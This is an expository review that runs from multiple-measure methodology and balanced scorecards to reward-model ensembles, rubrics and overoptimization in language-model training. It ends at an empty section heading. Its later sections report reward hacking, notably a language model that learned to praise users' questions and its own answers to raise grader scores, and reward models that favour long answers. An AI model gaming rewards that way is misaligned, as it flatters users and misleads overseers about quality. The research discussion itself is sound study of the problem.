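Jick also pointed out that researchers had few guidelines for deciding whether their results agreed. A questionnaire produces an average score and an interview produces an account of somebody's worries, so deciding whether the two match takes judgment. He did not think disagreement made a study a failure, since looking for an explanation can reveal something no single method would have shown.

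Thomas Cook (1985), in *Postpositivist Critical Multiplism*, and William Shadish (1993), in *Critical Multiplism*, extended the idea from measures to every choice in a study, including the question, the design and the analysis. When several options are defensible and nobody knows which is best, the researcher should use more than one. The multiplism has to be "critical" because options picked for convenience may all have the same bias. Shadish tells researchers to list the options for each task, work out the biases of each, and choose options whose biases differ. Agreement is informative when it holds across options chosen this way. The researcher should try to explain any disagreement, and should publicly defend any decision to handle a task in only one way.

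Options that are all biased in the same direction fail this requirement, however many there are. Campbell and Robert Boruch described a case in *Making the Case for Randomized Assignment to Treatments by Considering the Alternatives* (1975). Evaluators of education programs for disadvantaged children often compared the children in a program with better-off children outside it, and used earlier test scores to adjust for the difference. Test scores contain random error, so the adjustment was usually too small and the programs looked less effective than they were. Ten evaluations of this type could agree and all be too pessimistic. Assigning children to the program at random would remove this particular bias.

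Shadish's advice is more demanding than a call for more measures, and it gives researchers something to check. But researchers can only diversify against biases they have thought of. They also have to know the direction of each option's bias, which took a careful statistical argument to establish in the education case.

### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

Philosophers of science call a more general version of this claim the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence. Landes lists work by John Maynard Keynes, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel among the classical treatments of the thesis. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a simple model in which the thesis sometimes fails.

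*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) restates a simplified version of the model. A source reports yes or no on some hypothesis. The source is reliable with probability $r$, and a reliable source is always right. An unreliable source reports yes with probability $\alpha$, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The question is how confident we should be in the hypothesis after two sources have both reported yes.

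Two arrangements have the same $r$ and $\alpha$ but differ in variety. In one, the sources are reliable or unreliable independently of each other. In the other, either both are reliable or neither is. Bovens and Hartmann treat an unreliable source as a randomizer, so even when both sources are unreliable together, each still randomizes its report independently.

Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50 percent and $r$ and $\alpha$ are both .2. With independent sources, each gives a positive report with probability .2 + .8 × .2 = .36 if the hypothesis is true and .16 if it is false. Both give positive reports with probability .130 if it is true and .026 if it is false, which raises confidence to 84 percent. With a shared state, both give positive reports with probability .2 + .8 × .04 = .232 if the hypothesis is true and .032 if it is false, which raises confidence to 88 percent, so the less varied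 evidence confirms the hypothesis more.

The reason is that two unreliable sources would rarely both give a positive report by chance. Two positive reports are therefore evidence that the shared state is reliable, and in this example that evidence matters more than a second independent opinion. In general, independence is better only when $(1-\alpha)(1-r)$ is below one half. This condition fails when sources are probably unreliable and unreliable sources seldom give positive reports.

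Claveau accepts the arithmetic but thinks the model describes few real sources. If an economist computes the same correlation twice from the same data, the two results share a state, because whatever makes one misleading also affects the other. But the second result is the same number again, not a new coin flip. Likewise, a second search of the same ashcans would also miss the bottles that people had taken to the next county.

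His main example comes from physics. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to have measured neutrinos traveling faster than light. Repeating the measurement with the same equipment would have reassured hardly anybody, since physicists suspected an unknown fault that would affect every measurement in the same way. A second team, ICARUS, measured neutrinos from the same CERN beam with its own detector, so its result was independent of OPERA's detector but not of the beam. The official explanation was a defect in OPERA's own set-up.

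Claveau therefore changes one assumption. An unreliable source now has a fixed bias, toward yes with probability $\alpha$ and toward no otherwise, and sources that share a state also share the direction of the bias. These are the resulting levels of confidence in the hypothesis, again starting from 50 percent:

| Evidence | $r$ = $\alpha$ = .5 | $r$ = $\alpha$ = .2 |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 75% | 69% |
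| Two yeses, independent sources | 90% | 84% |
| Two yeses, shared state, random when unreliable | 83% | 88% |
| Two yeses, shared state, same bias when unreliable | 75% | 69% |

With a shared bias, the second yes adds nothing, because a second report from the same state could not have come out differently. Full independence is now better than full sharing whenever there is any chance that the sources are reliable. For ensembles of reward models, the shared-bias assumption seems closer to the truth than the randomizer assumption, at least for errors that a reward model makes consistently, such as preferring long answers.

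Real sources mostly lie between these extremes, as OPERA and ICARUS did. Claveau adds a number $d$ that runs from 0 for a fully shared state to 1 for full independence, and finds that more independence occasionally lowers confidence again. This happens in only about 2 percent of the possible combinations of $r$, $\alpha$ and $d$, and only when each source is at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable. In some of these cases, a second yes makes the hypothesis less likely than it was after the first.

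Landes replies that this way of measuring partial independence is inconsistent, and that the exceptions disappear with a better measure. A short calculation supports the complaint. In Claveau's scheme, the probability that both sources are reliable is $r^{1+d}$, the probabilities of matching biases follow the same pattern, and the mixed cases make up the remainder. With $r$ = .01, $\alpha$ = .7 and $d$ = .5, the probability that the first source is reliable while the second is biased toward yes is about −0.005, which is impossible. For these values the formula also puts confidence after two yeses slightly below the original 50 percent, although nothing in the model can make a yes more likely when the hypothesis is false. At least some of the exceptions therefore come from the formula rather than from how evidence works.

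A more serious exception concerns what the sources report on. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier add the consequences of a hypothesis to the model, so evidence can be varied by using independent sources or by testing different consequences. They find that testing different consequences does not always help, even when the sources are probably reliable.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company's staff have become anxious. The personnel office provides figures on sick days and resignations. Each figure has a 20 percent chance of rising if the staff are anxious and a 10 percent chance if they are not, independently of the other. The office's records have a 90 percent chance of being accurate. If they are not, they are equally likely to show increases in everything or in nothing.

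A reported rise in sick days raises the researcher's confidence that staff are anxious to 62 percent. If the office then reports that resignations also rose, confidence falls to 59 percent. If staff are anxious and the records are accurate, both rises would occur only 4 percent of the time. There is a 5 percent chance that the records are biased toward increases, and biased records always show both rises. The second report therefore mostly raises the suspicion that the records are bad. If the resignation figures came from an independent source of the same quality, the two reports together would raise confidence to about 73 percent.

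Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". The example also suggests that a set of measures can look varied because it covers different things, even when every figure comes from the same faulty instrument.

### When methods disagree

All of these calculations assume that the reports agree. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that in practice they usually don't. Philosophers call a result robust when several techniques with independent assumptions support it. The standard example is Jean Perrin's case for the existence of atoms, in which quite different experiments gave consistent values for the same constant. Stegenga thinks such examples look typical mainly because historians write about successes. Webb and colleagues had already remarked that attempts to confirm a result in several ways often produced inconsistent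 results, which were awkward to write up and hard to publish. If so, published studies make agreement look more common than it is.

Stegenga describes two forms of disagreement between results. Results can contradict each other, as when one experiment supports a hypothesis and another counts against it. They can also be hard to compare. An experiment on mice, a mathematical model and a doctor's clinical experience each describe something different, and a researcher needs further assumptions to treat them as evidence about one hypothesis. More varied methods may require more of these assumptions, so the variety that protects against shared error also makes agreement harder to recognize.

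His main case is influenza. When he wrote, experts disagreed about whether the virus spreads mostly through close contact and large droplets or also travels through the air on fine particles. Clinicians tended to favor the contact explanation, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and hospital staff seldom caught the disease unless they cared for patients at close range. Virologists and occupational health experts took the airborne route more seriously, and could point to mathematical models and to a grounded airplane on which one sick passenger had infected many others. Experiments from the 1960s, in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters with pores of various sizes, also suggested airborne spread, but researchers disagreed about how to interpret them.

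Health authorities had to decide anyway, since airborne spread would require expensive, individually fitted masks and contact would require only cheap surgical ones. Britain's Department of Health wrote that the "balance of evidence" favored droplets and contact, but did not explain how it had weighed the evidence. Stegenga objects that there is no accepted method for doing so. Giving more weight to the most relevant evidence does not solve the problem, because the experts also disagree about which evidence is relevant.

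Agreement between methods can also mislead. Several ways of preparing bacteria for the electron microscope showed what looked like a structure in the cell, the mesosome, which biologists now regard as an artifact of the preparation. Stegenga takes this example from the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, but it is contested, and the philosopher Sylvia Culp has used it to defend robustness. Stegenga also cites William Bechtel's observation that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an existing one, adjusting it until it gives the expected results. The new technique can then share the old one's errors even if it works on a different physical principle.

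Stegenga and Menon (2017) generalize this point by distinguishing two meanings of independence. Techniques can rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, or their results can be probabilistically independent. The first does not guarantee the second. The interviews and the bottle count in the dry town are independent only in the first sense, because the wish to hide illegal drinking affects both.

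Stegenga's claim that robustness is "worse than useless" when methods disagree seems too strong. A researcher who had only the interviews from the dry town would have no reason to doubt the figure of 60 bottles, but would know that at least one figure was wrong after seeing the sales figure of 130. In Claveau's model, sources that fully share a bias can never contradict each other, so a contradiction also shows that the sources do not share all their errors.

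The model provides a rule for weighing conflicting reports, if the researcher can supply the numbers. Suppose one source supports the hypothesis and another, independent of it, contradicts it, and $\alpha$ is .5 for both. If each is 50 percent likely to be reliable, the reports cancel and confidence in the hypothesis stays at 50 percent. If the supporting source is instead 80 percent likely to be reliable, confidence rises to 75 percent. The two sides in the influenza dispute had no agreed figures of this kind. The clinicians trusted the pattern of outbreaks more than the models and the experiments, and their opponents did the opposite.

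## Balanced scorecards and other sets of measures tied to rewards

Researchers whose measures disagree can leave a question open and collect more evidence, but a company that pays bonuses has to turn its measures into a sum of money. The recipients can also change their behavior to raise the measures. The best-known set of measures for companies is the balanced scorecard, which the accounting professor Robert Kaplan and the consultant David Norton introduced in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1992.

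### The four perspectives

Kaplan and Norton objected to running a company on financial results alone. Profit reflects past decisions and shows little of the skills, customer relationships and new products on which future profit depends. They kept financial figures as the final outcome and added three groups of measures that they expected to drive it. Kaplan (2010), in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard*, attaches a question to each group, or "perspective":

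| Perspective | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | How should we appear to our shareholders? | Profit |
| Customer | How should we appear to our customers? | On-time delivery |
| Internal process | Which processes must we excel at? | Defect rate |
| Learning and growth | How will we keep our ability to change and improve? | Training per employee |

The perspectives are supposed to form a causal chain. In a service company, for example, training improves service, better service makes customers more satisfied, satisfied customers stay longer, and loyal customers bring in more revenue. A fall in training might therefore be an early warning of a fall in revenue.

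The 1992 article also argued that managers who see all the measures together can tell whether they have improved in one area at the expense of another. A company can shorten its time to market by managing development better, or by releasing products that hardly differ from the old ones. It can cut set-up costs by setting up machines faster, or by producing bigger batches that then sit in a warehouse. Time to market and set-up costs look equally good either way, but a manager who also sees how much revenue comes from new products, or how much stock the company holds, may notice the difference.

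A balanced scorecard protects mainly against leaving things out. Most scorecards measure each thing only once, so if a satisfaction survey is biased, the defect rate does not correct it. Falling sales may eventually raise suspicion about the survey, but sales fall for many other reasons.

According to Kaplan's history of the scorecard, General Electric's headquarters staff proposed eight measures for its business units in the 1950s, including public responsibility and the balance between short-term and long-term goals. The company never built them into its management system or its incentives. Courts later convicted several units of fixing prices, and their managers blamed pressure to make short-term profits.

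The semiconductor company Analog Devices used a broad scorecard, with measures of delivery, defects, production and staff attendance as well as some financial figures. Its vice president of quality told Kaplan and Norton's research group that every quality measure had improved dramatically, but the share price had fallen by nearly 70 percent in three years. Kaplan thinks the scorecard probably contributed to the fall because it did not connect quality to anything customers would pay for. A share price can fall for many reasons, but the case shows that a whole group of measures can improve together while the company does badly.

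In *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, Ittner, Larcker and Randall looked for a more general pattern in a survey of American financial firms. Firms that used a broader set of measures than others with similar strategies were more satisfied with their measurement and had higher stock returns. Firms that said they used a balanced scorecard were also more satisfied, but their economic performance was hardly any better. Neither result shows causation, since a successful firm can more easily afford to measure many things.

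### Measures that evaluators ignore

A broad scorecard helps only if its readers use all of it. Kaplan and Norton wanted each unit of a company to have some measures of its own, suited to its strategy. Lipe and Salterio, in *The Balanced Scorecard* (2000), tested whether evaluators would consider these unit-specific measures.

Lipe and Salterio asked 58 business students to act as a senior executive at a clothing company and rate the managers of two divisions. One division sold clothes to teenagers and the other sold uniforms to businesses. Each division had a scorecard with 16 measures, four for each perspective. Half the measures were common to both divisions and half were unique to one. They varied which division did better on the common measures and, separately, which did better on the unique ones.

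If the students had used the whole scorecard, both changes would have affected the gap between the two managers' ratings, but only the common measures had a significant effect. Taylor (2004), summarizing the study, calls this a "common information bias". It probably occurs because evaluators can compare two divisions directly on a common measure but have to judge a result on a unique measure without a comparison. The bias removes much of the breadth the company wanted from a scorecard, since the unique measures are the ones that describe a division's own strategy.

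Later experiments suggest that the bias depends on what evaluators know and what they have to do. Banker, Chang and Pizzini, in *The Balanced Scorecard*, also found that evaluators relied more on common measures than on unique ones. But when evaluators received detailed information about a division's strategy, they gave more weight to measures linked to that strategy than to common measures. Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in *The balanced scorecard*, found that evaluators used the unique measures more if they had to justify their ratings to a superior, or if an outside party had vouched for the quality of the data. In an experiment by Kang and Fredin (2012), in *The balanced scorecard*, feedback about the importance of using every measure reduced the bias.

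Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006) even found that evaluators used both kinds of measure without such help (*Using the Balanced Scorecard*). In most of this research, people rate managers of invented companies and nobody's pay is at stake. It is therefore better evidence that people can overlook unique measures than of how often real supervisors overlook them.

### From the scorecard to the bonus

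Kaplan was cautious about tying the scorecard to pay. In an exchange quoted in Meyer's *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, Norton remarked that firms often hesitate to do this, and Kaplan replied that they should hesitate. He wanted them to try the measures for several months, perhaps a year, and check how reliable the data were, since some measures are subjective.

In *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (2003), Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer studied the bonus plans for branch managers in the western region of a large bank that they call Global Financial Services. In 1993, the bank introduced a bonus formula that gave fixed weights to financial and non-financial measures. Employees learned to earn large bonuses without raising profits. The bank then required them to reach minimum levels of financial results and customer satisfaction before they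 received certain payments, which made the formula hard to explain.

The bank then abandoned fixed weights. Supervisors rated each branch manager every quarter on several categories of performance, including finance, customers, control and people, and decided for themselves how much each category should count. According to the accounting professor James Martin, the article tests predictions from economics and psychology about the weights supervisors would choose. Economic theory suggests that supervisors should give more weight to measures that predict future profit, and that discretion lets them discount a figure they know an employee has manipulated.

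Supervisors gave most weight to financial results, although the bank had wanted balance. They ignored some measures that predicted later financial performance and used others that did not. They also changed their criteria from quarter to quarter and considered factors that were not on the scorecard. Branch managers complained of favoritism and said they did not know what the bank was rewarding. The bank eventually replaced the plan with a formula based only on revenue.

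This evidence comes from one region of one bank, and a better-designed plan might have lasted. Still, the bank tried the two obvious ways of combining measures, and both had problems. Fixed weights gave employees a formula to exploit, and supervisors' discretion left employees unable to tell what would earn a bonus.

*Performance Measure Congruity* models an employee who divides effort among several tasks and an employer who pays for measured results. In this model, if the employee does not mind risk and the scorecard is balanced, meaning that its measures together reflect the activities that create value, some set of weights on those measures produces exactly the effort the employer wants.

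A small example shows how gaming can undermine this. A branch manager can put effort into selling, service, or coaching customers before they answer a satisfaction survey. Each unit of selling or service adds a dollar to the bank's value, while coaching adds nothing. Each activity costs the manager half the square of the effort put into it, so the manager continues until the next bit of effort costs as much as it earns. A bonus of a dollar per unit of revenue leads the manager to do one unit of selling, the ideal amount, but no service.

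If the bank also pays for survey results, the manager provides some service. But if coaching raises the survey score as easily as real service does, the manager does equal amounts of both. The bank must ultimately compensate the manager for both, so its best choice is to pay only 50 cents per survey point. It then gets half the ideal amount of service and an equal amount of useless coaching.

The bank could solve the problem by sending inspectors posing as customers, whom the manager cannot coach, and basing the manager's pay on their ratings. A second survey of the same customers would not help, because they have been coached. The scorecard needed the survey because it had no other measure of service, but it also needs one that coaching does not affect.

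### One objective or several

Long before the balanced scorecard existed, the management scholar V. F. Ridgway collected cases in which single measures, sets of measures and composite scores had each done harm (*Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, 1956, also summarized by Martin). One public employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they hurried through interviews and spent too little time finding people jobs. Adding measures can correct this kind of neglect, but Ridgway pointed out that employees with several measures and no overall score have to guess whether improving one at the expense of another counts as progress.

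Michael Jensen, a financial economist, made this into a general objection in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). Suppose a price cut would raise a company's market share by two points and reduce its profit by $3 million. A manager told to maximize both share and profit has no way to decide whether to cut the price. The manager could defend either choice by pointing to the measure it favored, so the company cannot hold the manager to account. In Jensen's view, a manager with several objectives and no stated trade-off between them has no objective. He wanted companies to maximize their total long-run market value.

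Jensen complained that the scorecard gives no score. He wanted managers to keep looking at the other measures, and thought a set of them could work as an instrument panel that helps managers understand what creates value. But he objected to using the panel to judge performance.

Kaplan agrees that a company that bases bonuses on measured performance must either choose a single measure or state how much each one counts. But he regards pay as only one part of managing a company. He imagines an airplane cockpit whose only dial shows a weighted average of fuel, altitude, arrival time and distance from other aircraft. The pilot could want to arrive safely just as much as the passengers do and still be unable to fly the plane. Jensen also compared the scorecard to an instrument panel, so the two men disagree less about the uses of several measures than their language suggests.

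Kaplan and Jensen differ more over how well a single measure can stand for long-run value. A company that trains its staff this year may not profit from the training for several years, and investors cannot see how good the training was, so this year's share price does not fully reflect its value. Kaplan concludes that managers who maximize each year's profit or share price will not maximize value over ten years. This does not refute Jensen, whose objective is long-run value rather than this year's price. Choosing that single objective settles how managers should make trade-offs, but they still have to find a way to measure long-run value, which nobody can observe directly.

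One of Kaplan's cases gives some support to each side. Operators at a chemical plant were already receiving thousands of readings on temperatures, output and quality every few hours when their department manager introduced a daily income statement for the department. The statement helped them choose between quality and output when the two conflicted, and they went on to set production records for both. The single financial figure supplied the trade-off Jensen wanted, but the operators still needed the detailed readings to run the plant.

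### Why companies keep adding measures

Edvinsson and Malone, in *Intellectual Capital* (1997), list well over a hundred top-level measures used by the Swedish financial company Skandia. Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta offered an explanation for why measures multiply in *The Performance Paradox* (1994). They argued that a measure becomes less useful as people use it, because differences between good and bad performers shrink. Meyer (2010), in *The running down of performance measures*, traces this loss of usefulness to how people respond to being measured.

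Meyer and Gupta gave four reasons why the differences shrink. Poor performers may improve, or they may learn to raise the figure without improving. The organization may replace them with better people, or it may stop publishing the figures when embarrassing differences persist. One of their examples is major-league baseball, where the gap in batting averages between the best hitters and the rest narrowed over the decades.

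A narrower spread makes errors matter more. Suppose true service quality at a bank's branches has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points, and the survey has a random error of 5 points. The share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+5^2} = .80$$

If branches improve until the true spread is only 5 points, the share falls to .50, and at 2.5 points it falls to .20. The survey is still as accurate for each branch, but a ranking of branches now reflects mostly luck. If the spread has narrowed because everyone has learned to coach customers, the scores are also too high.

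Managers who still have to decide whom to promote or pay then look for a new measure. A measure that correlated strongly with the old one would often have lost its spread too, so only those weakly related to existing measures seem useful. Meyer and Gupta concluded that organizations accumulate weakly correlated measures and keep control partly by never defining performance exactly.

Campbell and Fiske recommended independence between methods of measuring the same construct, which the weak correlations do not by themselves show. Profit, staff morale and repeat business can be nearly unrelated because they are different things, or because some of them are poor measures. A manager cannot tell from a low correlation which explanation is right, and a set of measures built this way may include only one measure of each construct.

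### Several measures in schools

School systems have a similar problem, with better evidence of how far the measures go wrong. Many American states reward or penalize schools according to test scores. The education researcher Daniel Koretz uses the term "score inflation" for score increases much larger than the real improvement in learning. Koretz (2002) argues in *Limitations in the Use of Achievement Tests as Measures of Educators' Productivity* that simple systems of this kind can give teachers perverse incentives and seriously inflate scores.

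Test scores can be inflated because a test covers only a small sample of a subject. The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) treats scores as estimates from part of a much larger domain. If the geometry questions on a 40-question mathematics test always involve right triangles, teachers can drop other triangles from their lessons, and scores then rise faster than knowledge of geometry.

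In 1991, Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues reported that after one school district switched to a new test, third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year, then returned to its earlier level within four years. When the researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, for which teachers no longer prepared them, the pupils scored about half a year lower than earlier pupils had. Both tests were meant to measure third-grade mathematics, but much of the gain on each was specific to that test.

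Some advocates of school accountability recommend using more measures. NCIEA's *Multiple Measures in the Context of Accountability* (2011), a presentation from an American assessment center, cites Campbell's law and claims that several indicators "diffuse the pressure" on each one. It lists tests, performances, surveys, direct observation and administrative records as possible indicators.

A simple example shows when diffusion would work. Suppose a school's reward depends on the average of $k$ tests of the same subject, and each test has its own tricks. The school's incentive to teach the subject well is the same as with a single test, because real learning raises all the scores. Its incentive to practice the tricks for any one test falls to $1/k$ of what it would be with a single test, because each test counts for only $1/k$ of the average. If the burden of practicing rises with the square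 of the effort, inflation in the average score also falls to $1/k$. With four tests, three quarters of the inflation disappears. But if a single trick raises all four scores, such as learning to eliminate implausible multiple-choice answers, the incentive to practice it is as strong as with a single test, and the inflation remains.

Kentucky's experience in the 1990s suggests that the second case is a real danger. The state's accountability index covered several subjects, used written answers and portfolios of pupils' work, and included non-test figures such as attendance and dropout rates. In *The Validity of Gains on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron found that mathematics gains on the state's test were roughly four times as large as Kentucky's gains on a national test that carried no rewards. The somewhat different content of the two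 tests could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

In *Using Multiple Measures to Address Perverse Incentives and Score Inflation* (2003), Koretz thought additional measures could help but would not be enough by themselves. Adding history scores or arts participation to an index can stop schools from neglecting those subjects in favor of mathematics, but it does not make the mathematics score more accurate. Comparison with a second measure of mathematics exposed the inflation in Kentucky, and that measure was useful partly because schools had no reason to prepare for it. Koretz's later article for the teachers' union AFT, *Moving Beyond the Failure of Test-Based Accountability*, adds that pressure on test scores has made them less trustworthy as information about what pupils know.

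### Adding rewards for a language model

Engineers who train a language model often want several qualities at once, such as accuracy, completeness and a polite tone. They can train a reward model for each quality and add the results:

$$R(x,y) = w_1r_1(x,y) + w_2r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_kr_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_1$ might score the accuracy of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_1$ is the weight on accuracy. Each term scores a different quality, whereas an ensemble scores one quality several times. The sum is a scorecard with a formula for combining its measures, and it meets Jensen's demand for a single score, provided that the engineers can choose sensible weights.

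*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used three reward models of this kind. One penalized irrelevant or repetitive passages, one penalized factual errors, and one rewarded complete answers. The first tended to favor short answers and the third long ones, so changing the weight given to each reward model changed how much the language model wrote. The reward models did not measure which length users would prefer.

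A sum also allows a high score on one quality to make up for a low score on another. Kaplan calls some kinds of value in companies multiplicative rather than additive, because a new sales strategy may need trained staff, customer data and a new pay system, and fail if any one of them is missing. An answer about drug doses likewise fails if it is polite and complete but wrong. Meta's engineers avoided simple addition when they trained Llama 2, a language model released in 2023. They had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used the safety score alone if it was below a threshold or if they had marked the prompt as risky. The bank's minimum levels for its bonuses similarly prevented high scores on some measures from making up for a very low score on another.

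A measure's weight in the formula may also differ from its influence in practice. If accuracy scores vary ten times as much as politeness scores, equal weights make accuracy decide nearly every comparison. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a related problem in a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to one prompt. The method adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, and the worse answer earns neither. The training signal is the same whether the better answer earns one reward or both, because the division removes the difference between totals of 1 and 0 and totals of 2 and 0.

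Liu and colleagues instead standardize each reward before adding them, so that an answer that does well on both gets more credit than an answer that does well on only one. They report better results than the usual method in tool use, mathematics and coding. Standardizing could cause problems when a reward has run down in Meyer and Gupta's sense. If nearly every answer is already polite, the remaining differences in politeness scores may be mostly error, and dividing by their small spread magnifies that error.

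### Correlated parts and overoptimization

A weighted sum can be overoptimized like any other reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied how this happens in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One part of its reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had a suitable intention, such as answering a question. They judged the results with a separate combination of automatic measures.

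Each of the two rewards had a level beyond which further increases no longer improved the evaluation. This level depended on the other reward, because the two were correlated. Engineers who found the best level for each reward in a separate training run would therefore choose the wrong targets for training on both.

The arithmetic of selection suggests one reason why correlation matters. Take two equally variable scores with correlation $\rho$, both normally distributed, and choose answers whose sum is one standard deviation above average. Each score then rises, on average, by

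$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

standard deviations. With uncorrelated scores the rise is .71, with a correlation of .8 it is .95, and with a correlation of −.5 it is .50. The same amount of selection on the sum therefore pushes each of two positively correlated scores further, and may take both past their useful range sooner.

Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with a limit on each reward. During training, each reward's weight adjusts automatically, falling as the reward reaches its limit and turning negative if the reward exceeds it. This removes the incentive to keep raising a reward that is no longer informative. The method improved evaluation scores, but engineers need a trusted measure of quality to find the limits. In this experiment that measure was also automatic, so the result does not show how closely the limits would match people's judgments.

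### Rubrics as rewards

More recent work often replaces separate reward models with a rubric, a list of specific requirements for a good answer to a particular prompt. For a question about chest pain, the list might include telling the user to call an ambulance and naming the warning signs. Another language model, the grader, checks the answer against each item. The reward is the total weight of the items the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all items.

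In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, their best version scored about 30 percent higher in relative terms than a model whose grader had given each answer an overall mark without a rubric. The grader for the best version was given the whole rubric and gave one overall score, much as the bank's supervisors did. This worked better than adding up the items by formula, perhaps because the overall score could reflect how badly one serious omission spoiled an answer. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the test resembles the training and favors models that have learned to satisfy such lists.

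Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found wider gains in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They extracted a checklist from each user's instruction and graded the items with a language model, adding small programs for requirements that code could verify. Of the training methods they compared, theirs was the only one that improved the model on all five benchmarks, with gains of 4 points on one test of following instructions and 6 on another. The programs are useful because a program that counts words does not share a language model's biases in judging answers.

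Rubrics can also stop distinguishing between a language model's answers, once those answers meet every item. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers, where a reward has to separate excellent answers from very good ones. They therefore compare pairs of strong answers and write new items that capture the differences between them. Companies do much the same when they replace a performance measure that no longer shows differences, except that the new rubric items are meant to measure the same quality more precisely.

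Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built more than 10,000 rubrics for *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* and saw a language model exploit them. The model learned to begin answers by praising the user's question and to add remarks about how good its own answer was. The grader scored such answers higher although they were no more useful. Huang and colleagues studied the high-scoring answers, wrote a rubric that penalized both habits, and used it in later training.

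That correction worked because people had read the answers and recognized the trick. One grader usually marks every item on a 20-item rubric, so flattery that impresses the grader can raise the marks on many items at once. Adding items covers more of what makes an answer good, but engineers need another way of judging the same items to catch the grader's mistakes.

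## The case that reward-model ensembles work

An ensemble uses several reward models to judge the same quality. If the language model finds an answer that one of them overrates, the others may still score it correctly. In some experiments, ensembles stopped overoptimization almost completely and took little extra compute.

### Ensembles in early preference learning

Engineers were combining reward models before they used them to train chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players. A person watched two video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. Reward models learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robots and game players to earn a high predicted reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could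 do repeated backflips.

Christiano and colleagues normally used three reward models. They trained each one on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. They then put the three sets of scores on a common scale and averaged them.

They also used disagreement between the reward models to decide which pairs of clips to show people. They produced ten times as many pairs as they needed and chose those the models disagreed on most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a similar 2022 result for language, in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. However, picking useful questions is a different task from resisting exploitation.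 Coste and colleagues say they were the first to test whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models.

### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose $k$ reward models score an answer, and $R_i$ is the score from reward model $i$. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning these scores into one reward:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{mean:} &\quad \bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \\
\text{minimum:} &\quad \min_i R_i \\
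\text{mean minus a penalty:} &\quad \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The penalty is the variance of the scores, which measures how much the reward models disagree, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the engineers choose.

Suppose a user asks when the last train leaves, and the language model replies with three paragraphs on the history of the station. Four reward models give this answer 1 point. The fifth overrates long answers and gives it 6. A short, correct answer gets about 1.5 from all five. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the rules give these results:

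| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Correct time | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

With only the fifth reward model, the station history would win by 4.4 points. Under the mean it still wins, but by half a point, and under the other two rules the correct answer wins. If all five reward models had given the station history 6 points, it would have scored 6 under every rule.

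The minimum and the penalty are called conservative rules because they mark down an answer that even one reward model scores very differently from the rest. They can also mark down good answers. An excellent reply with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2 has a mean of 2.0, a minimum of −2 and a penalized score of 0, so both rules rank it below the short answer that four of the five reward models scored lower. Coste and colleagues accept that the minimum can reduce performance somewhat for this reason. However, the minimum needs no tuning, whereas the penalty needs a suitable $\lambda$. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the minimum but quadruples the variance, so the right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores.

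There is also a theoretical argument for the mean. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's scores are close to the true rewards on average over the answers the starting language model would give, then improvements in the score carry over to true quality. It then derives how quickly an ensemble's average approaches the true rewards as engineers add members. In the notation of the first section, averaging shrinks only the members' own errors $e_i$, so the shared error $c$ remains however many members they add.

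### Five reward models against a gold model

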